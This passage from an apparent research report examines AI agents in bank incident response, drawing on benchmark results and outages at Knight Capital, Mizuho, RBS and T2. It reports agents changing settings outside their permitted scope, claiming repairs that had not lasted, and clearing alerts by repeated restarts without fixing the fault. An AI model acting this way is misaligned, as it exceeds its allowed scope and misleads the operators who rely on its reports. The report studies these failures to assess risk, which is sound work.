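| Best result | 60.7% of runs both diagnosed and repaired | 2.4% of faults repaired in time | 59% of runs passed |

The percentages are not comparable, because the tests define success differently. In SREGym, a language model graded each diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checked whether the system had recovered. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. SRE-Marathon gave a third of a point for linking a fault's alerts to an incident, a third for naming the faulty service and component, and a third for repairing the fault before it ended. Incident-Arena gave credit only if the service stayed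 healthy under fresh traffic for three minutes, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

### Following the wrong clue

Live systems have many small disturbances unrelated to the fault an agent is diagnosing. Clark and colleagues imitated them by injecting two minor, self-correcting problems every five minutes, such as a service that restarts and recovers. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6 to 62.6 per cent, and the rate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 70.0 to 59.3 per cent.

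The agents' records show that they took the first plausible anomaly to be the fault. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but set that evidence aside because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was already investigating. Agents also had trouble with causes outside the application. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling and never proposed examining the disk.

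Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some used a standard remedy that happened to work, while others noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. Trial and error is useful in a test environment, where a failed attempt usually only wastes time, but it is riskier in a payment system, where the first attempt may already have sent money.

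### The right service and the wrong repair

SRE-Marathon was much harder. An agent ran every two minutes, had 110 seconds to work each time, and usually faced about six faults at once. It could read alerts, logs and source code, and it could restart services, change settings, roll back software or write a patch. For every change except a restart, the agent had to cite an incident it had already reported. Separate software blocked some dangerous operations, though no agent attempted one.

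Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3 out of 100, and almost all of its points came from grouping alerts and locating faults. It combines an ordinary alert-grouping program with one call to a language model each time it wakes. It was the only method to take any fault through all three stages, which it did for one of 57 faults in one run and two of 59 in another. Runbook, which has no language model, came second. It follows a fixed table of responses, such as rolling back when errors rise, and it repaired at least as large a share of the faults as any of the agents.

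Tian and colleagues then sorted the actions by the services they touched. With Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 46 per cent of Keep-agent's 69 actions touched no service with a live fault of its own. For another method, RAG, it was 47 per cent of 68 actions. But very few of these actions touched services that the fault in question could not affect. Many were probably aimed at services affected by a fault elsewhere, or came after the fault had ended.

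More often, the agent found the right component but chose the wrong repair. ReAct, a standard agent that reasons and calls tools in a loop, carried out 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted faults that nobody ever repaired. In one case Claude Code, running on one of the two test models, correctly identified a service whose settings named the wrong software version, which a rollback would have fixed. The agent first made two configuration changes that had no effect and attempted a third that the control layer rejected. It started the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

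The repair rates were near zero partly because the agents had little time. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and even the fastest method typically took almost seven minutes to make a successful repair. When Tian and colleagues gave ReAct five faults and left them in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten faults it repaired 18 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workload, but it suggests that agents are worst at choosing repairs when several faults occur together.

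SRE-Marathon tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because of their low cost, and acknowledges that neither is the most capable model available. It also did not put human engineers through the same hour, which most people would find very difficult. The results are therefore good evidence of how cheap agents fail under pressure, but they only weakly indicate what the best agents can do.

### Stopping before the system has recovered

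Incident-Arena tested stronger models, which did better. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, averaged over different amounts of reasoning. Older models from the same companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, passed 37 and 36 per cent. The paper gives three slightly different figures for the best single configuration, between 60 and 65 per cent. Because the test used only 20 incidents, Astra's true pass rate on similar incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 74 per cent.

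A bank would also care about consistency, because some faults recur night after night. Astra's average chance of repairing the same incident three times in a row was about 41 per cent.

Fu and colleagues compared the agents' actions with a reference solution for each incident. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every step of the solution, yet 41 per cent of those runs still failed. Often the agent declared success while a backlog was still draining, or left damage from the fault unrepaired. In other failed runs the agent spoiled a correct repair. In 145 runs it moved a maintenance task to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

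Agents also changed settings without permission in 448 of the failed runs. In most of those cases, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. The task's rules prohibited the change, but the agent's tools allowed it, as with the code freeze in the Replit case.

A small experiment shows how a brief observation can mislead an agent. The researchers altered one incident so that a hidden process broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after testing the database in the fraction of a second before it broke again. The agents reported what they saw but had not watched for long enough. In a bank, an agent that closes an alert this way also stops anyone else from investigating the fault.

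Alerts are equally unreliable for judging whether a repair has worked. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an earlier test, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect, by restarting services repeatedly until the alert cleared.

### Knight Capital, 2012

People also act on partial knowledge, sometimes with disastrous results. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of the country's trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. No AI agent was involved. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

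In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old trading function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly, but orders sent to the eighth started the old function.

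Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest the function. As a result, the eighth server kept trading on customer orders even after they were complete. Over the 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Senior staff could see a huge position building up, but they could not quickly work out where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. While orders continued to pour out, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC said this "worsened the problem", because those servers still had Power Peg and incoming orders now started it there too.

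The order does not explain the staff's reasoning, but removing the newest code is a natural response to a fault that appears on the day that code goes live. The same symptom could have come from faulty new code, which Knight would have needed to remove everywhere, or from one server missing the new code, which Knight would have needed to install there. Comparing the software on each server would have shown which repair was needed, but nobody did this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

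### Are agents any worse than people?

Knight's failure supports the objection that partial knowledge is not a special weakness of AI. An agent might even have done better, since it could have read all 97 emails and, with access to all eight servers, compared their software in seconds. But a program like Runbook, which rolls back the latest change whenever errors rise, would have repeated the staff's mistake more quickly.

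Disconnecting the servers from the market would have suited either cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do this. An agent that cannot tell two causes apart can look for an action that suits both, but stopping is not always safe in banking, because a payment held back for too long misses its cut-off.

People outperformed automated systems in the available comparison. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models' results in Incident-Arena suggest that the gap may have narrowed. DBA-Bench also covers only database faults, which are a small part of what a bank's operations staff deal with.

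Experienced staff have information that an agent usually lacks. They remember past incidents, and they can phone the engineer whose name is on the lock. Agents are faster, and in Incident-Arena they typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. But an agent that makes a wrong change just as quickly leaves colleagues very little time to notice and stop it.

### Would fuller context solve the problem?

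If missing information causes wrong actions, banks could prevent some of them by connecting the agent to the business calendar, the record of recent changes, the shift handover notes and an up-to-date map of dependencies. An agent that can see "payroll cut-off today" and "file locked by the payments team until 02:30" does not have to guess. At Knight, a list of software versions would have been enough to prevent the error.

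However, an agent cannot connect facts that nobody has written down. Other facts are written down but out of date. Amazon says an outdated internal wiki misled an agent and then an engineer. A wrong dependency map may be worse than none because it makes the agent more confident.

More material also gives an agent more to sort through. In a diagnosis test called ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that longer investigations did not produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored about 46 per cent. The test penalises agents for naming extra causes, which is reasonable for operations work because each one might lead someone to restart another service. In Incident-Arena, moving eight of the models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, a difference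 small enough to be chance, and more than doubled the cost.

The tests also show failures that more context alone would not fix. SRE-Marathon's agents could read the logs, the source code and a map of the services, but many still chose the wrong repair. Fu and colleagues cite another study, R2Act, in which 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. Agents also ignore information they have been given, and breaking an explicit instruction was the most common failure in the study of 547 coding incidents.

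Fuller context should therefore reduce wrong actions, but not enough to make agents safe to leave alone. The size of the reduction is unknown because none of the three tests compares the same agents with and without a business calendar or a record of colleagues' work. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and help with diagnosis, but much thinner evidence for agents that change systems. A bank that lets its agent remove the lock on the file, as well as explain it, is going beyond the best-tested uses.

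## What happens when a change goes wrong during overnight batch processing?

An agent that restarts a job or removes a lock at night changes one step in a long sequence, and the later steps use whatever that step produces. In 2011 Mizuho Bank, one of Japan's largest, ran nearly 30,000 jobs a night on its core banking system, according to the *Investigation Report* (2011) of the Special Investigating Committee on System Failures, an outside panel that examined a large failure at the bank. Software started the jobs automatically. A wrong repair can therefore affect many later jobs before anyone notices, and by then there may be too little of the night left to fix it.

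### How the jobs fit together

The length of a batch depends on which jobs have to wait for others. A simplified batch might have three main jobs. The first posts the day's transactions and takes two and a half hours. The second uses the new balances to calculate interest and takes two hours. The third writes the file of payments to other banks and takes an hour and a half. Each job has to wait for the one before it, so together they take six hours.

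These three jobs form the critical path, the chain of dependent jobs that takes longest. A delay to any of them delays the end of the batch by the same amount. Another job that spends an hour preparing a sales report from the posted transactions could start two and a half hours late without delaying the batch. If both the sales report and the interest job fail, an agent should repair the interest job first, but the two failures may look equally serious in an error log.

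Long jobs often save checkpoints, which are records of their progress. A job working through a million accounts might save one after every 10,000. If it stops at account 404,000, it can resume from 400,000 once the system has undone the last 4,000 changes.

Programs also lock records. While a job changes an account's balance, other programs cannot change that account, which prevents one update from overwriting another. The job normally releases the lock when it finishes with the record. If the job hangs, its locks can stay in place, and every other job that needs those accounts has to wait.

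A job that stops with an error before finishing has had an abnormal end, or "abend". It may have updated some accounts and not others, and its output file may be incomplete. The error code usually identifies the immediate cause, such as a full file, but an operator has to find out how much of the work was saved. The failure is visible, though, and the job scheduler holds back the jobs that depend on the failed one. A job that finishes normally with wrong results is more dangerous, because the scheduler starts the next job as usual.

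### A failure at 02:00

Suppose the six-hour batch starts at 22:00 and must finish by 06:00. It normally ends at 04:00, with two hours to spare. One night the interest job fails at 02:00, with two hours of work left.

| Response | Calculation | Batch ends |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from the checkpoint after half an hour's delay | 02:00 + 0:30 + 2:00 | 04:30 |
| Start the whole batch again at once | 02:00 + 6:00 | 08:00 |
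| Resume, discover at 04:30 that the checkpoint was bad, then start again | 04:30 + 6:00 | 10:30 |

Resuming from the checkpoint meets the deadline with an hour and a half to spare, while restarting from the beginning misses it by two hours. Any full restart after midnight will miss the deadline. But resuming is safe only if the fault has not damaged the checkpoint, and an agent that resumes without checking this could turn a two-hour delay into a delay of four and a half hours.

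With two hours of work left, the bank could spend until 04:00 on diagnosis and still finish the batch by 06:00. If an agent wakes an engineer at 02:00 and waits 40 minutes for an answer, the batch still ends at 04:40, so the agent would gain very little here by acting within the first minute.

A lost night takes much longer to make up. Suppose the bank abandons Monday's batch and has six extra hours of work. It must process Monday's transactions before Tuesday's, because Tuesday's opening balances depend on them.

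| Night | Hours of work waiting at 22:00 | Hours completed by 06:00 | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Thursday | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A nightly batch that needs six of the eight available hours leaves two spare, so the bank needs three nights to recover six lost hours. Customers could see out-of-date balances until Friday morning. Recovery time depends heavily on how busy the system is. If the batch needs seven hours a night, only one is spare and recovery takes six nights. If it needs all eight, the bank can't catch up without more machine time.

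This calculation assumes that the batch can run only at night and that nothing else goes wrong. The second assumption is optimistic because staff clearing a backlog often have to do unfamiliar work by hand.

### Four repairs and the harm they can do

An agent dealing with a failed job has four obvious repairs to try. Each is right in some circumstances.

| Repair | When it works | How it can do harm |
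|---|---|---|
| Restart the job | The system has undone the job's partial changes | The job posts the same transactions twice |
| Skip the job | No later job needs its results | Later jobs run with missing inputs |
| Reprioritise jobs | The machine has capacity to spare | Other jobs get too little machine time |
| Roll back the software | The old version can read the new version's data | The old version misreads or loses data |

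Suppose a job that credits salaries stops after 600,000 of a million accounts. Those credits remain in place, but the job saved no checkpoint to show where it stopped. Restarting it from the beginning pays 600,000 people twice. If each salary is £2,000, the bank has credited £1.2 billion by mistake, and some customers will spend the money before the bank takes it back. Programmers can make a job idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once, but an agent cannot assume that they did so for a job written decades ago. Duplicate debits were among the failures that resulted when Mizuho combined its predecessors' systems in 2002, according to Japan's banking regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2002).

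Skipping a job causes a less obvious problem. If an agent skips the interest job by marking it as complete, the scheduler starts the payment job on time, using balances that lack a day's interest. All the later jobs may finish normally, so the batch appears to have succeeded in the morning. To correct the error, staff have to find every job that used the wrong balances and rerun them in the right order. The earlier the skipped job comes in the batch, the more jobs they have to rerun.

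Moving a job to the front of the queue speeds up that job but delays others. An agent might give a late payroll job most of the processor, leaving too little for the job that records incoming payments, which then misses its own deadline. Engineers call this starvation. Locks can make it worse. If the payroll job needs an account that a low-priority job has locked, it has to wait for that job to finish, but the low-priority job now gets almost no processor time, so neither makes much progress.

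Rolling back software is risky because the new version may already have changed the data. For example, an upgrade might record amounts in pence instead of pounds, so that a £25 payment appears in the file as 2500. If the agent restores the old program but leaves the new file in place, the program will read the payment as £2,500. Restoring yesterday's file as well would avoid that error but discard every transaction since.

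### Mizuho's donation accounts, March 2011

Repairs caused much of the damage at Mizuho in 2011. After the earthquake on Friday 11 March, so many people sent money to one charity's account that the entries exceeded the limit the night batch could process for a single account. The batch failed at 22:07 on Monday. Staff raised the limit and ran it again, but the failure had destroyed some results that later jobs needed, and restoring them took nearly eight hours, according to the Special Investigating Committee's *Investigation Report (Executive Summary)* (2011).

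Mizuho had not designed the system to run the batch and its branch services at the same time. If the batch was still running at 06:00, the bank could either open late or suspend the batch, open the branches and run the remaining jobs by hand. At about 07:00 on Tuesday, staff followed a written procedure and suspended the batch. This prioritised opening the branches over sending payments, which could not go out until the batch was complete. At 17:00 about 310,000 payments were still unsent. Branches had entered some payments separately by hand, so staff had to cancel the duplicate entries before sending the whole backlog to avoid paying people twice.

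A second donation account stopped the batch again on Wednesday morning. This time staff removed that account's data and successfully ran everything else. But on Thursday, while deleting data they no longer needed, they also deleted some they still needed. Identifying and recreating the missing data took another 16 hours.

In total, Mizuho failed to send about 1.2 million payments on time, and about 1.01 million payments from other banks waited to be processed, so the harm also reached people who banked elsewhere. To get more machine time for the batch, Mizuho restricted cash machines and online banking over a three-day weekend, then worked out how to run the batch alongside its daytime services. It sent the last delayed payments on 24 March.

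No AI agent was involved, so any comparison with one is inference. An agent could easily have made the same decision to suspend the batch, because that was the documented response. Mizuho had written that procedure for failures near the end of the batch, but this one came near the beginning, with most of the work left. An agent might have done better by working out how many payments would remain unsent. Mizuho's systems staff did not discuss the risk of unsent payments until Tuesday evening. To raise it earlier, the agent would have needed to know that payments depended on the batch finishing.

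### RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, June 2012

The outage at RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank began when the group's technology staff rolled back a software upgrade. On Sunday 17 June 2012 they had upgraded the job scheduler shared by NatWest and Ulster Bank to what the FCA calls version 2A, a slightly modified form of version 2. During the first full batch, on Monday evening, the mainframe used more of its capacity than usual, slowed down and failed to complete several jobs. Staff reran the failed jobs by hand and finished the batch that night.

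On Tuesday they removed the upgrade and returned to version 1. They had tested going back to version 1 from version 2, but not from version 2A, which turned out to be incompatible with version 1. Many jobs then failed to appear in the queues, and unprocessed work began to accumulate.

Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. They had completed most of NatWest's batch by Wednesday morning, but Ulster Bank fell more than a day behind. Its next batch started before the previous one had finished, so the system held files and jobs from several days at once. These interfered with each other, so trying to catch up added to the backlog, whereas in the three-night example the backlog shrinks steadily.

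Disruption to most systems at RBS and NatWest lasted until 26 June. At Ulster Bank it lasted until 10 July, three weeks after the rollback. RBS had its own scheduler but was still disrupted because its batch needed information from the other two banks. The fault potentially affected 635 of the group's systems, 75 of which dealt with payments.

The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers, a tenth of the United Kingdom's population. Cash machines generally worked but displayed out-of-date balances, so some people could not withdraw their own money and others risked overdrawing. Standing orders went out late, and some statements contained duplicate entries. Businesses had trouble paying their staff.

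The FCA fined the banks £42 million, reduced from £60 million because they settled early. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined them another £14 million, its first financial penalty (*PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank*, 2014). The Central Bank of Ireland fined Ulster Bank's Irish company €3.5 million, according to RBS (2014).

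The FCA concluded that the group had not tested the rollback properly and had put too much at risk by running two banks on one scheduler. RBS reported that the group split the work among four schedulers in March 2014, one each for RBS, NatWest, Ulster Bank in Northern Ireland and Ulster Bank in the Republic of Ireland. The split reduced the blast radius, the set of systems and institutions that one wrong action can harm.

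No AI was involved, so any account of what an agent would have done is again inference. An agent would most likely have repeated the rollback, the standard remedy, which made matters worse here, as it did at Knight Capital. Staff had managed to complete Monday's batch with version 2A in place. That was a reason to keep it for another night while someone tested how to remove it, although it might have failed more seriously on Tuesday. An agent could also have reloaded jobs faster than the staff did, and so mixed several days' work together sooner.

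An agent might have been better at spotting the missing jobs. It could have compared the queues with the list of jobs due that night and held back the batch until they matched. It could also have checked whether anyone had tested rolling back from the exact version installed. But the FCA found that the group's change records were not always complete or accurate, so that second check might have given false reassurance. The FCA criticised the preparation but called the staff's handling of the incident satisfactory, which leaves less room for an agent to improve on the response.

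### Mizuho, February 2021

Umekawa reported for Reuters, in *Mizuho's corporate culture to blame for serial system failures, probe finds*, that Mizuho spent more than $3.6 billion replacing its core system after the 2011 failure. The bank designed the new system, MINORI, to confine a fault to the component where it began. It was fully in use by July 2019, but the bank had four failures between 28 February and 12 March 2021.

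The largest failure was on Sunday 28 February. It happened during a bulk run that started at 08:24 rather than overnight, but the mechanism was the same. Mizuho was switching 450,000 fixed-term deposit records to a new "e-account" service. The same run had to process about 250,000 month-end deposit transactions, according to Mizuho's April 2021 report, *株式会社みずほ銀行におけるシステム障害に係る対応状況について*. For each item, the system added an entry to a table used for cancelling transactions. The table could expand automatically, but its index, the file used to look up entries, could not. The index filled up at 09:50, and the fixed-term deposit system could no longer record any changes.

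The fault then spread to the cash machines. Any machine that tried to use the deposit system received an error, and Mizuho had programmed its machines to keep the customer's card or passbook when that happened. As errors accumulated, the parts of MINORI that handled cash-machine transactions began to shut down, so ordinary transactions failed too. At the peak, 4,318 machines were out of service. Machines kept 5,244 cards and passbooks, and the bank returned only 1,244 of them that day. Some customers waited by a machine for hours. Once staff had removed a card, the machine looked normal again and often kept the next customer's card.

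These details come from Mizuho's *株式会社みずほ銀行におけるシステム障害にかかる原因究明・再発防止について* (2021), the bank's June summary of the findings of an outside investigation. The system produced about 6,400 error messages in the first 15 minutes. By 11:30, staff had found the index that had filled up, but they overlooked the messages about the cash-machine shutdown. They did not discover the shutdown until 17:10, more than seven hours after the first errors, and restarting the affected parts of the system then took an hour and a half.

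Month-end transactions made the failure more likely because they were over a third of the 700,000 items. Mizuho's two reports do not give the index's capacity, so it is unclear whether the 450,000 deposit records would have fitted on an ordinary day. In *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc* (2021), the Financial Services Agency criticised the bank for carrying out the migration at month-end without properly considering the risk. It also found that Mizuho's leaders had been overconfident that MINORI would contain a fault, and had moved maintenance staff elsewhere and cut the maintenance budget. Mizuho now avoids software releases and bulk migrations at month-end unless the likely effects are small and it has prepared for a failure.

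An agent without the business calendar could have repeated the original mistake, because a Sunday morning, when branches are closed, looks like a good time for a bulk run. It might also have enlarged the index, seen deposits working again and closed the alert while thousands of cash machines were still down. Agents in Incident-Arena stopped too early in much the same way.

An agent seems most likely to have helped by sorting the error messages. The best agent in SRE-Marathon grouped alerts well, and combining thousands of deposit errors into one group would have made the few messages about a shutdown easier to see. After the failure, Mizuho itself planned to combine repeated errors. Before the run, an agent could also have checked whether every file had room for 700,000 more entries, if it knew that the index existed. All of this is inference from tests on other systems, since no AI agent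 took part in Mizuho's failure either.

The last of the four failures did delay an overnight batch. A storage device broke down at 23:39 on 11 March, and the backup did not take over. The batch started at 06:57, about seven hours late. Staff then made a mistake while restoring the foreign-exchange system. At 12:55, that system reconnected to the one that sends its payments, five minutes before the cut-off for foreign-currency payments to other Japanese banks, and 263 payments missed the cut-off. An agent might have followed the recovery steps more accurately, but there may have been no good instructions for the longest part of the delay, because the storage supplier had no established procedure for restoring the service quickly.

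## What happens when a change goes wrong during clearing or settlement?

If a bank's overnight batch goes wrong, the bank can usually rebuild the lost results because it owns the data and decides when to run the jobs. It has much less control over a payment it has sent to a clearing or settlement system. The system's operator sets the deadlines, and other banks hold part of the record and may also hold the money.

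### A settlement day

T2, the RTGS system for the euro, settled an average of 431,067 payments worth €1.93 trillion a day in 2025. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs it with the euro area's national central banks. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, each business day starts at 18:45 Central European Time the evening before. From 19:30 to 02:30, banks can move money between their own accounts, and other payment systems can settle. Retail payment systems use these hours to settle the net amounts their members owe. Banks can send payments to each other and for customers only from 02:30. The cut-off is 17:00 for customer payments and 18:00 for everything else.

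T2 settles a payment at once if the paying bank has enough money in its account. Otherwise the payment joins a queue, where urgent payments go ahead of normal ones. Some systems also look for queued payments that offset each other. If Bank A is waiting to pay B £50 million and B is waiting to pay A £45 million, settling both together takes only £5 million from A. The Bank of England added this function to its RTGS system in 2013, which reduced the money banks needed by 21 per cent on average, according to Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015). Queued payments are often waiting as intended, so an agent that treats one as stuck may try to repair something that works.

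Net systems settle in fixed cycles. ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, normally starts its settlement batch at 11:30 each business day, for trades made two business days earlier. It offsets each participant's purchases against their sales, then all participants exchange shares and money at the same time, so if one step fails, nobody settles.

At closing, T2 rejects payments that are still in the queue, so banks must resend any they still want to make. T2S, the linked system for securities, carries unsettled trades over to the next day and tries again to settle them. Resending everything left unsettled could be right in T2, but an agent that did this in T2S could create duplicates.

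### The same restart at four times of day

Suppose an agent restarts a bank's payment gateway, the software that exchanges messages with T2, and the restart takes 30 minutes.

| Restart begins | What T2 is doing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Settling payments continuously | Payments leave up to half an hour late |
| 16:45 | Nearing the customer cut-off | Unsent customer payments miss the day |
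| 17:45 | Nearing the final cut-off | Unsent payments between banks miss the day |
| 18:10 | Closed between business days | No payments are delayed |

By 17:00, T2 has typically settled 99.7 per cent of payments by number, but only 96.3 per cent by value. On an average day, that leaves about 1,300 payments for the last hour, worth roughly €70 billion in total and more than €50 million each on average. A dashboard that counts payments would show very little traffic at 17:45, and an agent could mistake this for a good time to restart the gateway.

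The effect of a failed change also depends on the date. On 30 April 2025, its busiest day by value, T2 settled €2.94 trillion, about 50% more than on an average day. The operator can delay the final cut-off when something goes wrong, but did so only six times in 2025.

### Why a payment is harder to undo than a ledger entry

Suppose a bank's software credits a customer with £500,000 instead of £5,000. If the error exists only in the bank's own ledger and the customer has not spent or moved the money, staff can post a correcting entry. But if the bank has sent the £500,000 to another bank through CHAPS, the payment is final and the receiving bank can use the money straight away.

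Restoring a database from a backup can make the problem worse. If the backup dates from 11:00 and the bank sent a payment at 11:05, the restored records will show that payment as still waiting to be sent. The bank may then send it again unless someone compares the restored records with the settlement system's.

### Restarting a gateway with payments in doubt

A gateway sends a payment and waits for the settlement system to confirm it. If the gateway stops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that knows only that the confirmation is missing cannot tell whether the payment never left the bank, is in a queue, or has settled.

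Restarting the gateway is safe if it then checks which payments the settlement system has received, but dangerous if it resends every unconfirmed payment. Suppose 200 payments are unconfirmed, each worth €4.5 million, the average in T2, and 150 of them have already settled. Resending all 200 would pay €675 million twice, unless the settlement system recognised the duplicates.

Confirmations can also go missing because of a fault at the operator. The ECB (2024) reported that banks using T2 stopped receiving them from 16:15 to 16:55 on 29 October 2024, shortly before the customer cut-off, because a database had run out of storage space. An agent at a bank could have wrongly concluded that the bank's own gateway was broken and restarted it. Staff at the operator, under the same pressure, decided to delay the cut-off for payments between banks but then failed to do so.

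When the Bank of England's RTGS system restarted after its 2014 outage, CLS, a system that settles foreign-exchange trades, received 22 duplicates. Deloitte recounts that CLS had to work out whether banks had sent the money twice or only the instructions. It had to separate payments that had gone through before the outage from those that staff had made by hand.

### Submitting the same file twice

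Suppose a bank sends a clearing system a file of 40,000 pension payments averaging £1,000, or £40 million in all. The system accepts the file, but its acceptance message is lost and an agent submits the file again. Pensioners could be paid twice, depending on what the agent sends and what the clearing system checks.

| What the agent sends | What would reveal the duplicate |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the file | The file's reference number |
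| A new file containing the original payments | The payments' reference numbers |
| A new file with newly created payments | Matching accounts, amounts and dates |

If the agent keeps the original references and the system checks them, resubmitting the file won't duplicate any payments. But if the agent reruns the job that creates the file, every reference may be new. Comparing accounts and amounts would still catch most duplicates, but if staff had corrected 1,000 of the pensions between the two runs, those amounts would no longer match. The check would stop 39,000 payments and let through 1,000, worth about £1 million. It might also stop genuine payments, such as two equal sums that the bank owes the same person.

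If no check stops the second file, the bank may still be able to withdraw it before settlement. After that, recovery depends on where the pensioners keep their accounts. Suppose 10,000 have accounts at the bank that sent the file and 30,000 have accounts elsewhere. The bank can correct the £10 million paid to its own customers in its own ledger, but it has to ask other banks to return the other £30 million. If 5 per cent of the recipients at those banks have already spent the extra pension, £1.5 million will be missing until they repay it. The bank also needs an extra £30 million when the cycle settles, which could leave it short of money for other payments.

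### Switching to a site whose data lag behind

Operators keep a second site in case the main one fails. Switching to it, called failover, is safe only if the second site has an up-to-date copy of the records.

Between 07:00 and 08:00, T2 typically settles about 14 per cent of the day's payments by number and 7 per cent by value. On an average day that is about 17 payments a second, together worth nearly €40 million. If a second site were 30 seconds behind, a hypothetical lag that does not describe T2's actual design, its records would lack about 500 payments worth €1.2 billion. The recipients would already have confirmations and might have passed the money on, while the second site would still show it in the payers' accounts. Reopening from the second site's records at once would let the payers spend the money again.

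An operator can keep the backup site from lagging behind the main site by confirming a payment only after both have recorded it. This makes confirmation slower, and corrupted records are still copied to the backup. An agent therefore needs to know how old the backup copy is and whether it could contain the original fault, but the alert that the main site has failed may include neither piece of information.

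### A maintenance job during business hours

On Wednesday 24 February 2021, a fault disrupted all 14 of the Federal Reserve's services for banks, including Fedwire, which handles large payments in the United States. The Fed's systems usually process more than $3 trillion a day, according to DCD's *Federal Reserve interbank payment system suffers outage*. A spokeswoman attributed the failure to "an automated data center maintenance process that was inadvertently triggered during business hours" and called it human error. Banking Dive (2021) reported that such jobs normally run after hours.

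Fed staff noticed the disruption at 11:15. Fedwire was down from about 12:40 until 15:15, according to the Associated Press (2021). The Fed said all services were back by 19:27, according to Retail Banker International. The outage affected payment deadlines, but in its statements the Fed did not give the value of the delayed payments or explain how someone came to start the job. It later said it had taken steps to make Fedwire resilient "including to the point of failure", according to Electronic Payments International. This probably means recovering records up to the moment the system stopped, which would leave fewer payments in doubt.

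### Two deletions that exposed old faults

The Bank of England's outage began with a change that its staff considered routine. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 October 2014, they transferred a CHAPS membership from a bank to its subsidiary by adding one member to RTGS and deleting another. Nobody had deleted a member since 2008. After that, the Bank had added a function for offsetting payments and a link to a backup system, introducing three defects that tests had not found.

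In the weekend tests, every bank exchanged £1 payments with the new member, but the existing members did not pay one another. RTGS opened on Monday at 05:50. At 06:02 one existing member tried to pay another, and settlement stopped. The outage lasted about nine hours.

A deletion also stopped ASX's settlement system, CHESS, from completing the day's batch on Friday 20 December 2024. ASX's *CHESS Batch Settlement Incident Review* (2025) traces the fault to 2014, when ASX introduced a managed-funds product but did not update the code that calculates how much memory the batch needs. Spare memory hid the error for ten years, until ASX removed a user.

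Removing a user can cause a memory shortage, as a simplified example shows. Suppose CHESS reserves memory in pages that hold 10 records each. It calculates that it needs space for 101 records and reserves 11 pages, enough for 110. The true number is 105, so everything fits. After one user leaves, CHESS calculates that it needs space for 100 records and reserves only 10 pages. The true number is now 104, so the batch runs out of memory and fails.

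An organisation might consider it safe to let an agent tidy up a system by removing an old member or user. The Bank of England had judged changes largely by their size and cost, and this one was small and cheap. RTGS had also achieved 100 per cent availability in each of the five preceding years, which made the change look safer than it was. A better warning sign was that nobody had carried out the operation since the last major software changes. An agent could check for this if the change records were complete.

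### A hardware fault and a wrong diagnosis

The T2 outage of 27 February 2025 began when a hardware component in the storage system and the mechanism that should have taken over from it failed at the same time. Problems started at 08:07 in T2S and at 10:15 in T2, according to a statement from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, quoted by Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

The ECB first suspected the database but later found that the problem was "actually due to an infrastructure component", according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). That mistake delayed the failover. TechSpot explains that switching sites could have reproduced a database fault, so staff made extra checks first. They did not identify the real cause until the afternoon.

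Services resumed after 18:00. The ECB says T2 was unavailable for about ten hours and T2S for about eight, but ESMA's start times suggest these figures are the wrong way round. The ECB's account does not give the value of the delayed payments. T2 typically settled only 15 per cent of a day's value by 08:00, so it probably still had a large share of the €1.93 trillion daily average to settle when it stopped.

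### Where the hours went

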